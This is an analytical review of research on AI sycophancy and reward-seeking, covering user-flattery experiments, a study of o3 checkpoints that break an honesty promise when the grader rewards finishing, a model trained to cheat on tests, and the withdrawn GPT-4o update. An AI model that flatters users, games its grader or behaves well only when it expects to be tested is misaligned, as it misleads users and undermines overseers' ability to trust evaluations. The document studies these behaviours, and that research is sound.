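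Cheng and colleagues then studied the effect on people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had blamed the writer, and read an AI response that either took their side or blamed them. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

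Participants whose assistant took their side rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1.45 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 in the real ones. Yet they rated the responses 9% better in both experiments, trusted the assistant more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They called the assistant objective and fair about as often as the other participants did.

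A user's approval can therefore favour an answer that makes things worse for someone else, such as the sister who doesn't get an apology. A developer who trained on these ratings would be training the assistant to take users' sides. These results are weaker evidence that the answers were bad for the users. Repairing a friendship is often good for both people, in which case the flattered user loses too. But apologising to an exploitative flatmate may help only the flatmate. Cheng and colleagues measured what participants intended and how they rated the assistant, but didn't follow either party to see how the conflict ended.

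The comparison in the real conflicts was also between two partisan assistants, one that always defended the participant and one that always blamed them, although the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous situations. Some participants who blamed themselves less may have been right. The 0.49-point difference shows that an assistant's stance changes people's willingness to make amends, but without a group that received balanced advice, we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from reproach.

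The study also doesn't show why the models took users' sides. A volunteer, which serves the user as it thinks best, would endorse his conduct if it thought doing so was good for him, while an ambassador would endorse it because he seemed to want that. A model might also have weighed everyone's interests and disagreed with the forum.

A useful test would put the same dispute to a model twice, once from each person's account. A model that weighed both people's interests should reach the same verdict both times. If it finds whoever is asking blameless, it either favours the user's interests or defers to the user's judgment.

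An example from Cheng and colleagues shows how to separate those two. A user says he thinks he did something wrong, and the model assures him that he did what was right for him. The model has flattered him by contradicting his stated opinion. An assistant that relied on his judgment would have agreed that he was at fault. The reassurance suggests a concern for his comfort or for winning his approval. A test that counts only agreement with the user's claims would record the answer as independent.

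### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Sanctions are hard to study because a model that aims for a good score and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two aims by making them conflict.

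They define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This is very close to Rehfeld's responsiveness to sanction.

The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and screencast scripts, that described what graders reward. None of the documents described a model acting on this information, since the model being trained might have copied the behaviour. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

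At first they taught models about one party's preferences at a time, which failed. A model that learns that graders like a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to help users. So they trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader prefers a style and the users or OpenAI's leadership prefer its opposite, and in the other the preferences are the other way round. If G is the grader, D the other party, f a feature of the answer and R the rate at which the feature appears, the gap is

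R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, three models were each trained to please a known party (graders, users or leadership), and the gap correctly identified that party each time.

They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards the results. These copies had received no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

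| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues usually compare odds, because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100 and so understate large effects. Changing the story about the grader roughly doubled the early model's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late model's odds by nearly 70.

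The 9% is as important as the 87%. A test of the late model while it believed that graders reward honesty would have shown it keeping its promise more than nine times in ten. The model's honesty depended on its belief that honesty would be rewarded, and it went against what the model had learned about its developers' wishes.

A wider set of 14 coding tests gives some evidence that responsiveness to graders can change while the source of judgment stays much the same. The tests involved style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, against leadership and against an invented European law. When the tests set users, leadership and the law against one another, the gaps between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Because these style choices harm nobody, the tests don't cover whose good is at stake.

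The researchers also measured another model, a version of gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted an average of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results come from coding, and Højmark and colleagues caution that the same model might rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders on tasks like those in its training. Their finding therefore doesn't show that chat assistants flatter people to get a score. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this type of reinforcement learning, and didn't find the same effect. This was one person's course project, and the two models may have had very different amounts of training, but it suggests that reinforcement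 learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

### Habits of pleasing and pleasing for a reward

A model that agrees out of habit, because agreeable answers scored well in training, does so whether or not there are signs that it is being graded. A reward-seeking model would stop agreeing if it expected its grader to dislike agreement.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who worked on the o3 study, draws a related distinction between reward-hacking and seeking reward. Meinke uses "reward-hacking" for getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A well-known program did this in a boat-racing game by going in circles to collect points. The program had no information about a grader, so it wasn't seeking reward in the relevant sense. A model that could cheat on a coding test, but refrains because a grader might notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Meinke sometimes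 prefers the name "grader-sycophancy", since the model is trying to please an overseer it imagines, who may have nothing to do with training.

The two conditions need different remedies. Suppose assistants A and B both endorse 80% of bad plans, A from habit and B because it expects users to rate its answers. The developer then trains both with a strict grader that penalises these endorsements. A's habit weakens, and it now endorses 20% of bad plans in tests and perhaps 25% in ordinary use. B learns to avoid endorsing bad plans when it expects a strict grader. It endorses 20% in tests but still endorses 80% in ordinary use, where it expects a user to rate the answer.

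The figures are invented, but they show why a developer can't judge the remedy by the test it trained on. Højmark and colleagues point out that the standard way to correct a bad habit is to train on more varied examples, including ones where the habit gives the wrong answer. This may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also scores well on the new examples, leaving training nothing to correct. For B, the developer would have to change what the model expects to be rewarded in ordinary use, or make its answers depend less on that expectation.

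Asking a model for its reasons is a poor way to tell A from B. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two copies of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their written reasoning but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases.

It also matters why a model seeks reward. It might pursue a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, as one politician enjoys office and another needs it to carry out a programme. Højmark and colleagues' measure counts both as reward-seeking while someone is watching. A model protecting another objective would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer affect that objective.

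### How pleasing spreads in training

Flattery can become more common in a model even when graders don't reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulated model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Another trait, which did not affect the reward, became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones.

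For example, suppose a model writes 50 good answers and 50 poor ones, and 30 of the good ones and 10 of the poor ones flatter the user. If training makes good answers 20% more common and poor ones 20% less common, the share that flatters rises from 40% to (30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 100, or 44%. Biologists describe the same process with the Price equation, in which the change in a trait's average equals its covariance with reproductive success, divided by average success. Here the covariance is 0.44 − 0.40, or 0.04, and average success is 1, so the share rises by four points. The share would not have changed if flattery had been equally common in good and poor answers, and training could not have increased it if no answer had flattered the user.

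Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test, for example, the argument that reward-seeking spreads because it works in many settings. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

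Suppose a developer can run 1,000 practice attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. If there are 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one kind can be practiced in 100 attempts. If there are 100 kinds, it can be practiced in only 10. Working out what the grader wants is useful on every task, so that strategy can be practiced in all 1,000 attempts in both cases. More variety therefore favors it relative to the special tricks.

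*Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between initial frequency and diversity is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold fall in the strategy's initial frequency requires diversity to rise by a roughly constant factor. Toy models leave out most of what happens in real ones, so this result is a reason to look for the effect in real training but weak evidence of its size.

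If the hypothesis holds, the two remedies conflict. Varied training is the natural way to break a habit of agreeing with users, because a narrow habit fails on many of the new examples. But it may also encourage a model to think about its graders. A developer could then see sycophancy scores fall across many tests while the model's behavior comes to depend more on whether it expects a test.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

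The best-known case of sycophancy in public use is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It shows that a developer can unintentionally change how agreeable an assistant is, and that users will notice. But several explanations fit what users saw.

The updated model may have relied more on users' opinions, in which case it would have agreed with a user's false claim even when nobody could reward it. It may have given more weight to how users felt than to what was good for them or for anyone else. It may have learned a stronger habit of praise, which need not have affected its judgment if praise and agreement are as separate as Vennemeyer and colleagues found. Or it may have been anticipating users' ratings. Withdrawing the update would have ended the problem in every case, so the fact that it worked doesn't favour any one of these explanations.

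The rollback didn't return users to an assistant free of sycophancy either. Cheng and colleagues used a GPT-4o version from November 2024, before the update. They chose their four imagined disputes because that version cleared people whom the Reddit forum had blamed.

The public complaints may be compatible with participants' preference for flattering responses in the same study. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people could turn against an assistant's praise once they recognise it as flattery, as they do with an insincere friend. The GPT-4o update seems to have flattered people obviously enough to annoy them, while participants in the experiments mostly received support that they took for a fair assessment. If so, complaints would reveal obvious flattery but not flattery that people fail to recognise.

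Someone with access to both versions could still learn more by giving each the same bad plans and separately varying whether the user has expressed a view and whether the model expects a rating. If the updated version endorsed more plans only when users had expressed a view, its source of judgment had changed. If it endorsed more only when it expected a rating, its responsiveness had changed. If endorsements rose equally in every condition, that would suggest a general habit of agreeing.
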